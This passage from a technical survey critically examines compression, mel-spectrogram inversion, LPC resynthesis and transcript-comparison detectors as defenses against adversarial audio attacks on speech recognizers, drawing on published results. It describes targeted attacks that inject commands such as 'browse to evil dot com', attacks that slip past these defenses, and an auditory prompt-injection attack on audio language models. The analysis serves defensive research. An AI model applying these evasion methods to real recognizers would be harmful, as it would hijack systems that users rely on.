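The weights a<sub>k</sub> describe the resonances of the vocal tract, and the remainder e<sub>n</sub> represents the buzz or breath that excites them. The encoder updates the weights every 10 to 20 milliseconds, often enough to follow the speaker's changing mouth shape.

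Most of the savings come from the remainder. In code-excited linear prediction, the method behind AMR and Speex, encoder and decoder share a codebook of possible remainders. The encoder tries candidates, passes each through the vocal-tract filter, compares the result with the real speech and transmits the number of the best match. Rajaratnam and colleagues give the filter that Speex applies before the comparison:

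$$W(z) = \frac{A(z/\gamma_1)}{A(z/\gamma_2)}$$

Here A is the prediction filter, and γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> control how much error the encoder allows near the strong resonances, where the voice masks it. These codecs still take hearing into account, but their main restriction is that the output must resemble sound a vocal tract could produce.

AMR was developed for mobile phones. Its original version takes 8,000 samples a second, so it removes everything above 4,000 Hz. IETF's *RFC 6716* defines Opus for bitrates from 6 to 510 kbit/s. Opus contains a predictive codec from Skype and a transform codec of the same general kind as AAC. In its speech mode, the predictive codec handles all frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, the full range of a recording with 16,000 samples a second.

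The restriction is severe but still leaves an attacker many possible signals. G.729, an internet telephony codec, encodes each 10-millisecond frame of 80 samples in 80 bits, which allows 2<sup>80</sup> different encodings per frame.

### The argument for compression as a defense

The case for putting a codec in front of a recognizer rests on three premises:

1. The perturbation is inaudible.
2. Codecs discard what is inaudible.
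3. The recognizer needs only what is audible.

If all of these assumptions held, compression would remove the perturbation and leave the transcript intact. Andronic (2020), in *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise*, traces the MP3 version of this idea to Schönherr and colleagues, who in 2018 built attacks with perturbations hidden below the masking threshold. Schönherr's group suggested that an MP3 step would force attackers to use audible sounds, which would at least make people suspicious.

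The weakest premise of this defense is that adversarial perturbations are inaudible. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged -31 dB, and Andronic points out that their attack did not account for what people can hear. The perturbations in Andronic's own tests sounded like short bursts or cracks in the voice. Audible perturbations are a problem for this defense because a codec that works perfectly will preserve them.

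*aaeCAPTCHA* (Hossen and Hei, 2022) shows that compression can fail badly as a defense. It adds perturbations to the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that people can still solve them but recognizers can't. These perturbations don't need to be inaudible. They could change each sample by up to 350, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 dB, and were computed without accounting for codecs. After compression with MP3, AAC, Opus or Speex, DeepSpeech's word error rate on 500 such recordings was still between 99% and 107%. MP3 lowered the error rate by less than nine percentage points on seven of eight other recognizers, and raised it from 35% to 51% on Google's cloud service.

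Codecs only roughly remove what people cannot hear. An MP3 encoder is designed to keep the errors it introduces below the masking threshold, not to delete every sound below it. The encoder stores a lot of inaudible detail when it has bits to spare, and it deletes audible sounds when it has too few. It also calculates the threshold from the recording it receives, including any adversarial perturbation. Very faint sounds in a pause may become audible if the listener turns up the volume, and Brandenburg and colleagues say that commercial encoders therefore set the absolute limit below which they treat sound as inaudible very low.

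The last premise is better supported. Andronic notes that developers train recognizers on large MP3 collections such as Common Voice and get excellent results, but these are mostly high-bitrate files. Earlier researchers found that MP3 at 24 kbit/s and below made older recognizers much less accurate, because it cuts off high frequencies and leaves holes in the spectrum where it has set coefficients to zero. A listener may not notice a hole next to a loud sound, but a recognizer that takes the logarithm of the energy in each band gets a very unusual value there.

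### Two tests on DeepSpeech

Das and colleagues attacked each of the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice with five target phrases. No attack produced its target phrase after MP3 or AMR compression, but the word error rates were less impressive.

| Treatment | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% |

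Compression stopped the attack from achieving its goal, but it did not give the user a working recognizer. AMR recovered more of the attacked speech than MP3 but led to about 9 more errors per 100 words on clean speech. Das and colleagues don't give the bitrates, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from modeling the voice and how much from compressing harder.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-aided Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ran the same attack on a larger scale, producing 4,070 attacked recordings, all with the same 64-character target. They transcribed each recording before and after compression and flagged it if the two transcripts differed by more than a set amount.

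| Codec | Reported false negative rate | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.729 | 4.6% | 0.02% |
| MP3, 64 kbit/s | 10.7% | 0.02% |
| MP3, 96 kbit/s | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 5.1% | 0.02% |

The table probably treats clean speech as the "positive" class, as a caption elsewhere in the paper does, so a false negative would be a false alarm on a clean recording. On that reading, the codecs missed about one attack in 4,070 and raised false alarms on 5% to 11% of clean recordings, with the most at the lowest MP3 bitrate. The usual reading, in which a false negative is a missed attack, is much less plausible because the heaviest MP3 compression would then have missed the most attacks.

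The attack failed even at 128 kbit/s, which is hard to explain by masking. If the recordings had DeepSpeech's usual 16,000 samples a second, the encoder had 8 bits for every coefficient and hardly needed to discard anything.

Zhang and colleagues also compared waveforms before and after compression and got a signal-to-noise ratio of -2.80 dB for every codec and bitrate. This probably reflects a delay, because codecs tend to shift a recording slightly. When two waveforms of equal energy no longer line up, their difference has about twice the energy of either, which gives a ratio of 10 log<sub>10</sub>(1/2), or about -3 dB. Hossen and Hei report between -3.1 and -3.2 dB for AAC, Opus and Speex, presumably for the same reason. Neither set of figures measures how much of the perturbation the codecs removed.

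### Four codecs on one-word commands

Rajaratnam and colleagues compared four codecs on the one-word command classifier that Yang and colleagues had also used. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a recording and keeps the most promising versions, so it needs no gradients. They generated 1,800 attacked clips, selected 1,800 clean ones and flagged a clip if the classifier's answer changed after the clip passed through a codec. They report precision and recall, and because the two groups were the same size, the share of clean clips flagged can be calculated from those figures.

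| Treatment | Attacked clips that changed | Clean clips that changed |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 70.7% | about 5% |
| AAC | 81.2% | about 4% |
| Opus | 81.8% | about 5% |
| Speex | 88.5% | about 6% |
| Panning and 1% lengthening | 82.4% | about 4% |

Speex did best, which fits the idea that a voice model is a better filter than a general model of hearing. But Opus, which also has a voice model, did no better than AAC.

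The last row matters more. Panning changes the balance between the left and right channels, and lengthening stretches the clip by 1%. Neither removes inaudible sound, yet together they caught more attacks than MP3, AAC or Opus. The simplest explanation is that these perturbations failed after almost any change to the recording. A changed answer also need not be the right one, so the table says nothing about how often the codecs restored the original word. (Rajaratnam and colleagues went on to combine the treatments into a joint detector.)

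### MP3 against adversarial and ordinary noise

The most detailed early study is *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, by Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), with further results in Andronic's thesis. They trained four copies of a recognizer built with the ESPnet toolkit on VoxForge, a collection of about 130 hours of English speech. They used uncompressed audio for one copy and MP3 at 128, 64 and 24 kbit/s for the other three, so they could test whether a recognizer adapts to compression.

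Their attack was untargeted and took a single step. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the recognizer's loss J depends on each input value and moves every value by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here x was the mel spectrogram, not the waveform. With ε at 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the attack roughly doubled or halved the energy in every band. Before they could apply compression, the researchers had to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound, which meant estimating the phase that a spectrogram leaves out. They compressed the result at 24 kbit/s. The table gives character error rates.

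| Training audio | Clean | Attacked spectrogram | Rebuilt as audio | Rebuilt, then MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 17.8% | 70.5% | 62.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 kbit/s | 18.8% | 72.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| 64 kbit/s | 18.6% | 71.8% | 63.1% | 56.5% |
| 24 kbit/s | 20.2% | 69.0% | 60.5% | 55.3% |

Andronic and colleagues report that error rates fell by 19% to 21%, but that figure compares the MP3-compressed audio with the attacked spectrogram. Well over half of the improvement came from rebuilding the audio from the spectrogram. MP3 compression itself removed 5 to 7 percentage points, or 8% to 10% of the errors, and error rates stayed about 38 points above those for clean speech.

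The thesis's error breakdown for the model trained on uncompressed audio suggests that even this overstates the benefit. MP3 reduced the extra text in the transcripts but brought them no closer to what the speaker had said. Inserted characters fell from 24.4% to 19.1%, while substitutions fell only from 29.4% to 28.8% and deletions rose from 8.7% to 9.7%. The recognizer got 61.9% of the original characters right before compression and 61.5% after it.

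Andronic and colleagues also estimated signal-to-noise ratios. Most were negative before MP3 compression and positive after it, and they conclude that MP3 removed adversarial noise. There are good reasons to be cautious about using this result as evidence either way.

The rebuilding step starts from random phases, so two waveforms rebuilt from the same spectrogram can differ, and comparing them would count that difference as noise. According to the thesis, the encoder turned the volume down to 70%. If the same setting applied here, it could have lowered the measured noise by 3 dB without removing any of it. The statistical test (p = 0.039) compared the heights of 50 histogram bars instead of the ratios of the roughly 8,000 individual recordings.

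In a more informative control experiment, Andronic and colleagues added white, pink, brown (mostly low-frequency) and babble noise to clean speech at six levels, from 30 dB down to -10 dB, and compressed the results to MP3 at 24 kbit/s. Compression made the transcripts worse in all 24 cases. With white noise at 10 dB, for example, the character error rate rose from 32.7% to 51.2%. They take this as evidence that MP3 reduces adversarial noise specifically.

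Part of the rise is unrelated to the noise. Brown noise at 30 dB barely changed the error rate, which was 17.9% against 17.8% for clean speech, but compression raised it to 25.3%. The published figures come from the model trained only on uncompressed audio. The lack of MP3 audio in its training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because Andronic saw similar behavior in the other three models, including the one trained at 24 kbit/s.

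The contrast between ordinary and adversarial noise is probably real, but masking is a poor explanation for it, because the attack was audible and MP3 is supposed to keep audible sound. A better explanation is that ordinary noise harms recognition by covering up speech, and compression removes still more of the speech. An adversarial perturbation instead depends on a precise pattern fitted to one recording and one network, and rounding errors disturb that pattern. Andronic similarly notes that the ordinary noise was independent of the utterance, while the adversarial noise was tailored to it.

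Another result in the thesis fits this explanation. When the model trained on uncompressed audio transcribed attacked recordings from the 64 kbit/s set, its error rate was 50.7%, compared with 62.2% on the uncompressed set. Andronic discusses this as a mismatch between audio formats and says the experiment can't isolate the cause. But Andronic apparently calculated the perturbations in each set using the model trained on that format. If so, switching to a different copy of the network disrupted the attack about twice as much as MP3 did.

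### Attacks that made no attempt to survive

None of the attackers in these four experiments prepared for compression. Zhang and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the attacker knew everything about the recognizer except the defense. The genetic algorithm never tested its candidates on compressed audio. The fast gradient sign method is weaker still because it takes only one step and cannot correct a bad one, while Carlini and Wagner's attack takes up to 5,000 steps.

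This makes it impossible to tell whether the codecs removed something an attacker needs or merely disrupted a fragile adversarial perturbation. The 1% lengthening and the 128 kbit/s result both suggest the second. Rajaratnam and colleagues accepted that an attacker who knew about a single treatment could optimize against it, and Andronic suggested doing so by calculating gradients through the compression stage.

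## Rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram or a model of the vocal tract

A codec is designed to return a waveform close to the original. Reconstruction defenses instead reduce the recording to a short description of how it sounds, discard the waveform and synthesize a new one from the description. The new recording can sound much like the original while matching it at hardly any individual sample, so g(x) ≈ x holds only in how the recordings sound. Any part of the perturbation that doesn't affect the description is lost.

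Hussain and colleagues included two transformations in WaveGuard that rebuild speech, one from a mel spectrogram and the other from a model of the vocal tract.

### From a waveform to 80 numbers a frame

Mel extraction starts with the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each frame. For frame m and frequency k, it computes

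$$X_m[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\, x[n + mH]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

where N is the number of samples in a frame, H is the number of samples from the start of one frame to the start of the next, and the window w fades the frame in and out at its edges. Each result is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the frequency, and its phase gives the point in the cycle that the wave has reached.

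The defense discards all the phases, combines neighboring magnitudes into mel bands using weighted sums, and then takes logarithms. If A is the list of magnitudes in one frame and M is the matrix of weights, the mel spectrogram of that frame is log(MA).

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) used 80 bands and 50-millisecond frames, with a new frame every 12.5 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame has 800 samples, of which 200 are new, so the mel spectrogram keeps only 80 values for every 200 new samples.

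| Description of the sound | Numbers per frame step | Numbers in a four-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 200 | 64,000 |
| Magnitudes and phases | 802 | about 257,000 |
| Magnitudes only | 401 | about 128,000 |
| 80 mel bands | 80 | about 26,000 |

Because the frames overlap, the magnitudes outnumber the samples two to one even without the phases. Discarding the phases therefore loses little information in principle, although recovering them is difficult. The pooling reduces the description to less than half the size of the waveform. The defender can undo the logarithm exactly unless the software also clips the values.

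Suppose a band adds two neighboring magnitudes, 10 and 2, with equal weight and stores 12. The usual approximate inverse splits the total evenly and rebuilds both magnitudes as 6. If the attacker changes the originals to 11 and 1, the band still stores 12, so the rebuilt magnitudes stay the same. Changing them to 11 and 2 raises the stored value to 13, and the inverse spreads the change over both frequencies. With 401 magnitudes and 80 sums, there are at least 321 independent ways to change a frame without changing its mel values.

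The pooling is uneven, though. With a common formula for the mel scale, 80 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz are about 22 Hz apart at the bottom and 270 Hz apart at the top. The magnitudes being pooled are 20 Hz apart, so the lowest bands hardly merge anything. This may matter, because *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 recordings before and after an untargeted attack and found that the changes were concentrated in the lower mel bands, where pooling removes the least.

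### Guessing the phase

Inverting the spectrogram means undoing the logarithm, estimating the 401 magnitudes from the 80 bands and then finding phases to go with them. No one can recover the phase of a single complex number from its magnitude. But with these settings every sample lies in four frames, and the phases in those frames have to describe the same stretch of sound. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm* explains how the standard method exploits this:

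1. Give every magnitude a random phase.
2. Convert the result to a waveform by transforming each frame back and adding the overlapping frames together.
3. Apply the short-time Fourier transform to that waveform.
4. Keep the new phases, put the wanted magnitudes back, and return to step 2.

Each round spreads information between neighboring frames and frequencies, and the phases gradually become consistent with each other. The method can get stuck on a wrong answer. In Aalto University's examples, it recovers a high-pitched tone decently and a low-pitched one badly. Rebuilt speech has good overall quality, but the distortion is fairly easy to hear.

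Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe another difficulty. Magnitudes computed from a real signal always match some waveform, but those estimated from mel bands may not match any, because each has been smeared across its neighbors. Griffin-Lim can then only produce a waveform whose magnitudes are roughly right.

Wu and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two losses. They studied speaker verification, which checks a person's identity from their voice, and rebuilt recordings from the full set of magnitudes, from mel bands, and with a neural vocoder, a network trained to turn mel spectrograms into realistic speech. The attacks did not account for the reconstruction. The table gives equal error rates, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The perturbation limits are presumably on the 16-bit scale.

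| Treatment | No attack | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 74.0% | 90.6% | 99.3% |
| Griffin-Lim, all magnitudes | 3.9% | 39.5% | 66.7% | 95.2% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel bands | 3.8% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 88.4% |
| Neural vocoder, mel bands | 3.4% | 30.4% | 52.2% | 87.6% |

Discarding and re-estimating the phase lowered the error rate by about 35 percentage points against the quietest attack, and mel pooling lowered it by another 13. Most of the benefit came from a step that is supposed to lose almost nothing, which suggests that errors in the estimated phases disrupted the perturbation. Neither step helped much against the loudest attack.

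### Keeping the vocal tract and replacing the voice

WaveGuard's other reconstruction uses the prediction model behind the speech codecs, called linear predictive coding or LPC, with p weights that act as a filter. The defender finds the weights by least squares, choosing those that leave the smallest remainder:

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_p} \; \sum_n \left( x_n - \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k \, x_{n-k} \right)^2$$

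This is ordinary linear regression. For the samples 100, 80, 66 and 50 and a single weight (p = 1), the best value is about 0.80. It predicts 79.9, 63.9 and 52.7 for the last three samples, leaving remainders of 0.1, 2.1 and -2.7.

Real speech needs more weights. Hussain and colleagues fit a separate set for each 25-millisecond window, with windows overlapping by half. They tried orders from 4 to 40 and chose p = 20. Two weights can describe one resonance, so an order of 20 allows up to ten. That is slightly more than an adult vocal tract needs, since it has roughly one resonance per 1,000 Hz, or about eight below 8,000 Hz.

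AMR and Speex also encode the remainder, because a phone call should sound like the person speaking. Hussain and colleagues discard it. They generate random noise u (whose seed becomes important once an attacker tries to imitate the defense) and pass it through the filter:

$$y_n = \sum_{k=1}^{p} a_k \, y_{n-k} + u_n$$

Finally, the synthesizer adds the overlapping windows together. Each window has 20 weights and adds 200 new samples, so a four-second clip takes 6,400 weights, a quarter of the size of the mel spectrogram. The synthesizer also needs the loudness of each window.

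Noise is a reasonable substitute for breath, as in an "s" or an "f", but vowels get their sound from the regular pulses of the vocal cords. Replacing those pulses with noise removes the pitch and makes speech sound like a whisper. English is still mostly intelligible, although pairs such as "sip" and "zip" become harder to tell apart. The damage could be worse in Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes words.

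### Does the attacker have to change the speech?

Hussain and colleagues argue that a perturbation can survive LPC only by changing the filter weights. Those weights carry the phonetic information in speech (which sounds the speaker made), so the attacker has to modify that information itself. They also argue that a perturbation able to survive in a mel spectrogram will be hard to keep inaudible. This reasoning doesn't apply to rounding or filtering. Mehlman and colleagues similarly argue that because engineers built the mel scale around hearing and speech, it should keep the words, but there's no reason to expect it to keep a perturbation that doesn't resemble speech.

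The attacker does lose some freedom. With LPC, for instance, a perturbation that changes only the remainder has no effect. Adaptive attacks on both methods had to be much louder than attacks on WaveGuard's other transformations.

But an attack that changes the weights may not noticeably change the speech that people hear. The defense does not round the 6,400 weights, so the attacker can change each of them slightly, and a listener may not notice small changes to a resonance that a recognizer responds to. The mel spectrogram and the vocal tract model both discard information that matters little to people, but neither guarantees that what remains affects a network the same way it affects a person.

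In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack speech recognition without adding a signal directly to the waveform. They convert speech into the internal features of WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, change those features by at most 10% and synthesize new audio with a vocoder. They choose the changes to make Whisper's "small" version less likely to write the correct words. Because a speech synthesizer can already produce the perturbation, rebuilding the speech may not remove it.

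The attack raised Whisper's word error rate on English from 4.8% to 75.4%. With WaveGuard processing the audio first, the rate was still 57.0%, even though the attack was not designed to get past WaveGuard. The same defense cut the error rate under a standard waveform attack from 61.1% to 15.5%. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings got only 5.5% of the words wrong, so the phonetic content was nearly intact for human listeners.

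This is limited evidence about mel inversion and LPC. The results list the defense only as WaveGuard, a name that covers five transformations. The strongest waveform attack did almost as well, at 55.4%, so an attack doesn't have to sound like speech to get through. The attack was also untargeted, and making a recognizer mistranscribe a sentence is easier than making it write a particular command, which is what Hussain and colleagues mainly had in mind.

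### Recognizers that already use mel features

A more basic objection to mel inversion is that a perfect inversion would not stop the attack. Whisper takes a mel spectrogram as input, and DeepSpeech computes its features from mel bands, so a perturbation that fools either recognizer must change the mel values. If the rebuilt recording had exactly the same mel values as the adversarial one, the recognizer would receive the same features and produce the same wrong transcript.

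Pooling removes 321 ways of changing a frame, but this doesn't help the defense, because the attack wasn't using them. A recognizer that uses the same frames and bands can't detect those changes either, and the gradient the attacker follows never points towards them.

Hussain and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the inversion is far from perfect. Estimating the magnitudes and phases distorts the waveform enough that the mel features the recognizer computes from the rebuilt audio differ from those of the input audio. They also tried between 5 and 256 mel bands, found that the defense worked with widely varying numbers, and suggest that phase estimation may be the reason.

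The reply explains why the defense can work, but it weakens the original argument. If the protection comes from errors in the inversion, it has little to do with the mel scale matching human hearing, and a more accurate inversion would protect less. The experiment by Andronic and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They had altered the mel spectrogram itself, and rebuilding the audio undid little of the damage.

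If the defense and the recognizer use different frames, mel inversion can still remove detail that matters to recognition. Whisper's frames last 25 milliseconds, so a defense with 50-millisecond frames blurs details that Whisper could otherwise use. LPC also removes detail that a mel-based recognizer could have used and an attacker could have changed. Near the bottom of the frequency range, 80 mel bands can show individual harmonics of a voice, whereas 20 LPC weights describe only a smooth curve with a few peaks.

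Mehlman and colleagues found further evidence that the method of synthesis matters at least as much as the mel spectrogram. They put two neural vocoders, both of which rebuild speech from a mel spectrogram, in front of the speech recognizer DeepSpeech2 and ran an untargeted white-box attack. With MelGAN, the word error rate was 84.2%, compared with 87.9% without a defense. With Parallel WaveGAN, it was 39.2%, compared with 85.6%. They suspect the results differ because Parallel WaveGAN also takes random noise as an input, which makes the attacker's gradients vary from one step to the next.

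*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) also found a WaveGAN vocoder useful as a defense. Against a targeted attack designed to be inaudible, the vocoder helped a recognizer called Espresso recover most of the true transcript, with a word error rate 4.4% to 15.8% higher than normal. The protection weakened when the attacker had a copy of the vocoder.

### The cost in time and accuracy

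Reconstruction takes much longer than the simpler operations, but less time than recognition. Hussain and colleagues timed each step on an ordinary processor and averaged the times over 100 recordings.

| Step | Seconds per recording |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.001 |
| Shelf filters | 0.035 |
| Downsampling and interpolation | 0.148 |
| Mel extraction and inversion | 0.569 |
| LPC | 0.781 |
| Transcription by DeepSpeech | 2.540 |

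Mel inversion adds about 22% to DeepSpeech's running time and LPC about 31%. WaveGuard also transcribes each recording twice, once before the transformation and once after. The second transcription adds more time than either reconstruction unless the operator runs the two transcriptions in parallel.

The effect on clean speech is harder to determine. Hussain and colleagues give the example of "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", which DeepSpeech transcribed identically after mel inversion and after LPC, but a single sentence is weak evidence. When Liao and colleagues tested WaveGuard, it raised Whisper's word error rate on clean English from 4.8% to 6.8% and its character error rate on clean Mandarin from 6.3% to 7.7%.

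The vocoders did more damage to accuracy on clean speech. MelGAN raised the error rate from 11.0% to 14.8%, and Parallel WaveGAN from 12.7% to 17.6%. Mehlman and colleagues got these figures only after retraining the recognizer separately for each vocoder, on a mixture of 70% rebuilt and 30% original speech with noise added to all of it, because the original recognizer performed poorly on the vocoders' audible artifacts. Having to retrain removes one of the main attractions of an input transformation, which is that an operator can add it to an existing recognizer without changing the model.

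## Recovering the words and detecting the attack are different claims

An operator can use a transformation g for recovery or for detection. For recovery, the system transcribes g(x) instead of the original recording x, in the hope of getting the speaker's words back. For detection, it transcribes both recordings and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. Damage to clean speech matters much less in detection, because the system acts on the transcript of x when there is no alarm, and honest users are affected only by occasional false alarms.

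Filtering can reveal an attack without recovering the speaker's words, as a sample transcript from Hussain and colleagues shows. The speaker said "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and Carlini and Wagner's attack made DeepSpeech transcribe it as "browse to evil dot com". After WaveGuard's shelf filters were applied, the transcript became "srown to withe cot gom". The filters recovered none of the speaker's sentence, but they changed the transcript a lot, which is enough to detect the attack.

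### WaveGuard's alarm rule

WaveGuard raises an alarm if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold t:

$$\frac{\text{edits}\big(f(x),\, f(g(x))\big)}{\max\big(\text{length of } f(x),\ \text{length of } f(g(x))\big)} > t$$

This differs slightly from the usual error rate because neither transcript has to be correct, and dividing by the length of the longer one caps the result at 100%. Turning "browse to evil dot com" into "srown to withe cot gom" takes 10 edits, and both have 22 characters, so the rate is 45%. The threshold for the filters on DeepSpeech was 32%, so the detector flags this recording as an attack.

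On the same recording, mel inversion recovered the speaker's sentence with one letter missing, which also revealed the attack. Quantization failed at both tasks on another recording. The attack had made Lingvo, a Google recognizer, output "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and after quantization Lingvo output "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts differ by 6 edits in 43 characters, or 14%, well under the 26% threshold for detection.

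The detection rule assumes that small changes to a recording alter the transcript much more for adversarial audio than for clean speech. A detector therefore measures the same fragility that made early recovery results look good.

### Measuring a detector without choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold t catches more attacks but flags more clean recordings. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean recordings flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

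Suppose three clean recordings have error rates of 5%, 10% and 40%, and three attacked ones have 35%, 70% and 80%. The attacked recording has the higher error rate in eight of the nine possible pairs of one clean and one attacked recording, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### Results against attackers who ignored WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues tested the five transformations on 100 Common Voice recordings and an attacked version of each. Besides Carlini and Wagner's attack, they used two targeted attacks on Lingvo that Qin and colleagues published in 2019. One keeps the perturbation below the masking threshold, and the other is designed to work despite room echo. They also used a universal attack, which adds the same perturbation to every recording and is meant only to garble the transcript. The table shows the share of recordings, clean and attacked together,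 that the detector classified correctly.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, inaudible | Qin, room-robust | Universal | AUC, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 6,000 samples a second | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0.91 |
| Quantization to 6 bits | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Shelf filters | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion, 80 bands | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 0.97 |
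| LPC, order 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 0.91 |

Detection of the targeted attacks was nearly perfect, even for the attack designed to withstand room echo, and the choice of transformation hardly mattered.

Universal attacks are harder to detect because they garble the speaker's sentence instead of replacing it with a different one. When g breaks a targeted attack, the transcript changes a lot because the attacker's phrase has little in common with what the speaker said. A garbled transcript may still share many characters with the original, so even a full recovery changes it less. The universal attack was also weaker, with only 81% of its examples changing the transcript by more than half. If Hussain and colleagues kept the rest in the test, some of the misses were recordings that the attack had barely affected.

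*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) reports a similar gap for a different kind of detector, which looks for unusual probabilities in the recognizer's output. A simple version had an average AUC of 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but 0.60 against an untargeted genetic attack that made the recognizer get only 18% to 44% of the words wrong.

Pizarro and colleagues also tried detecting attacks by comparing transcripts made before and after applying a 7,000 Hz low-pass filter followed by a noise suppressor. They tested this on seven recognizers covering four languages, with thresholds that aimed for at most 1% false alarms. Average accuracy was 90% to 97%, or 88% to 95% when the harmless recordings had background noise. However, these attacks were easy to detect because the team had optimized them to evade the probability-based detector, which made them very loud, and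 had not optimized them against the filter.

The alarm rule also needs a transcript to compare. Audio language models reply to speech with open-ended answers, so *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the models' output scores before and after four of WaveGuard's transformations. Every AUC was below 0.6.

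### How strong the transformation should be

If the transformation g is too weak, the perturbation survives, the transcripts from before and after g both contain the attacker's phrase, and the detector raises no alarm. If g is too strong, it also changes the transcripts of clean recordings, and the detector can't distinguish them from attacks. Hussain and colleagues found that detection AUC peaked at a middle setting for most transformations.

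The best setting for detection can be far too strong for recovery. Quantization to 6 bits leaves 64 levels, a step of 1,024 on the 16-bit scale. When Yang and colleagues used that step for recovery, DeepSpeech got 31% of the words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings. WaveGuard can tolerate such errors because its detection threshold for quantization on DeepSpeech is 44%, so the transcript of a clean recording can change by many characters without the recording being flagged as an attack.

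*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a single transformation recovers the words and how well it detects the attack. The transformation uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in small steps. The defense first adds a few steps' worth of random noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, and the network then estimates the clean speech. The researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 900 Common Voice sentences of three lengths. The ranges in the table cover the three lengths, and "characters right" is 100% minus the character error rate.

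| Noise steps | Attacks that produce the target phrase | Characters right, attacked | Characters right, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71–94% | 19–25% | 78–86% |
| 1 | 0–1% | 35–43% | 72–76% |
| 2 | 0% | 40–46% | 65–67% |
| 5 | 0% | 44–46% | 47–51% |

Two steps stopped every attack, which Kühne and colleagues describe as a complete defense. It is complete only in that the attacker's phrase never appears in the transcript, where more than half of the characters are still wrong. With five steps, the transcripts of attacked and clean speech are almost equally bad.

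The same model then served as a detector, with two steps and a threshold of 57%. It caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of clean recordings, because it damages clean speech so much.

A bot has to recover the words to solve the adversarial audio puzzles of Hossen and Hei, so detecting that a recording is adversarial doesn't help it. Quantization, smoothing, downsampling and filtering lowered DeepSpeech's word error rate on these puzzles from 112% to 85% at best, and DeepSpeech solved no more than one puzzle in 500 at any setting. Quantization helped some other recognizers more. It raised the share of puzzles solved by one of them, Jasper, from 4.4% to 16.4%.

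### Letting several codecs vote

Different transformations distort a recording in different ways, so one may reveal an attack that another misses. Rajaratnam and colleagues combined their four codecs with a band-pass filter and the panning-and-lengthening step. Each of the six counts as one vote for an attack if it changes the one-word command classifier's output.

They tried several ways of combining the results. Under majority voting, three votes of six are enough to flag an attack, because ties count as attacks. They also learned a threshold from half of the data, which was two votes. Another method uses, instead of votes, the largest difference between the classifier's output scores before and after any of the six treatments. They also trained decision trees on all the output probabilities. The false alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

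| Detector | Attacked clips flagged | Clean clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speex alone | 88.5% | about 6% |
| Three votes of six | 88.1% | about 4% |
| Two votes of six | 91.2% | about 6% |
| Largest score difference | 92.4% | about 28% |
| Boosted decision trees | 94.4% | about 13% |

The gain over Speex alone is small. Two votes caught about 3 percentage points more attacks at a similar false alarm rate, and three votes mainly reduced the false alarms. The decision trees caught the most attacks, but they were trained on examples of the same genetic attack they were tested on. Rajaratnam and colleagues expect them to adapt less well to other attacks than simple voting.

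Most of the two-vote detector's false alarms were on clips that the classifier had mislabeled. The classifier was right about only 40.4% of the clean clips that the detector flagged, compared with 92.7% of those that the detector let through. When the classifier can barely recognize a clip, the label changes easily, even without an attack. Asking the speaker to repeat the command would therefore often be sensible even when the alarm is false.

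### Why a 1% false alarm rate is too high

Rajaratnam and colleagues report a precision of 93.5% for the two-vote detector, meaning that 93.5% of its alarms were real. That figure depends on their test set, in which half of the clips were attacks. If a share p of recordings are attacks, and the detector flags a share T of the attacks and a share F of the clean recordings, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,T}{p\,T + (1-p)\,F}$$

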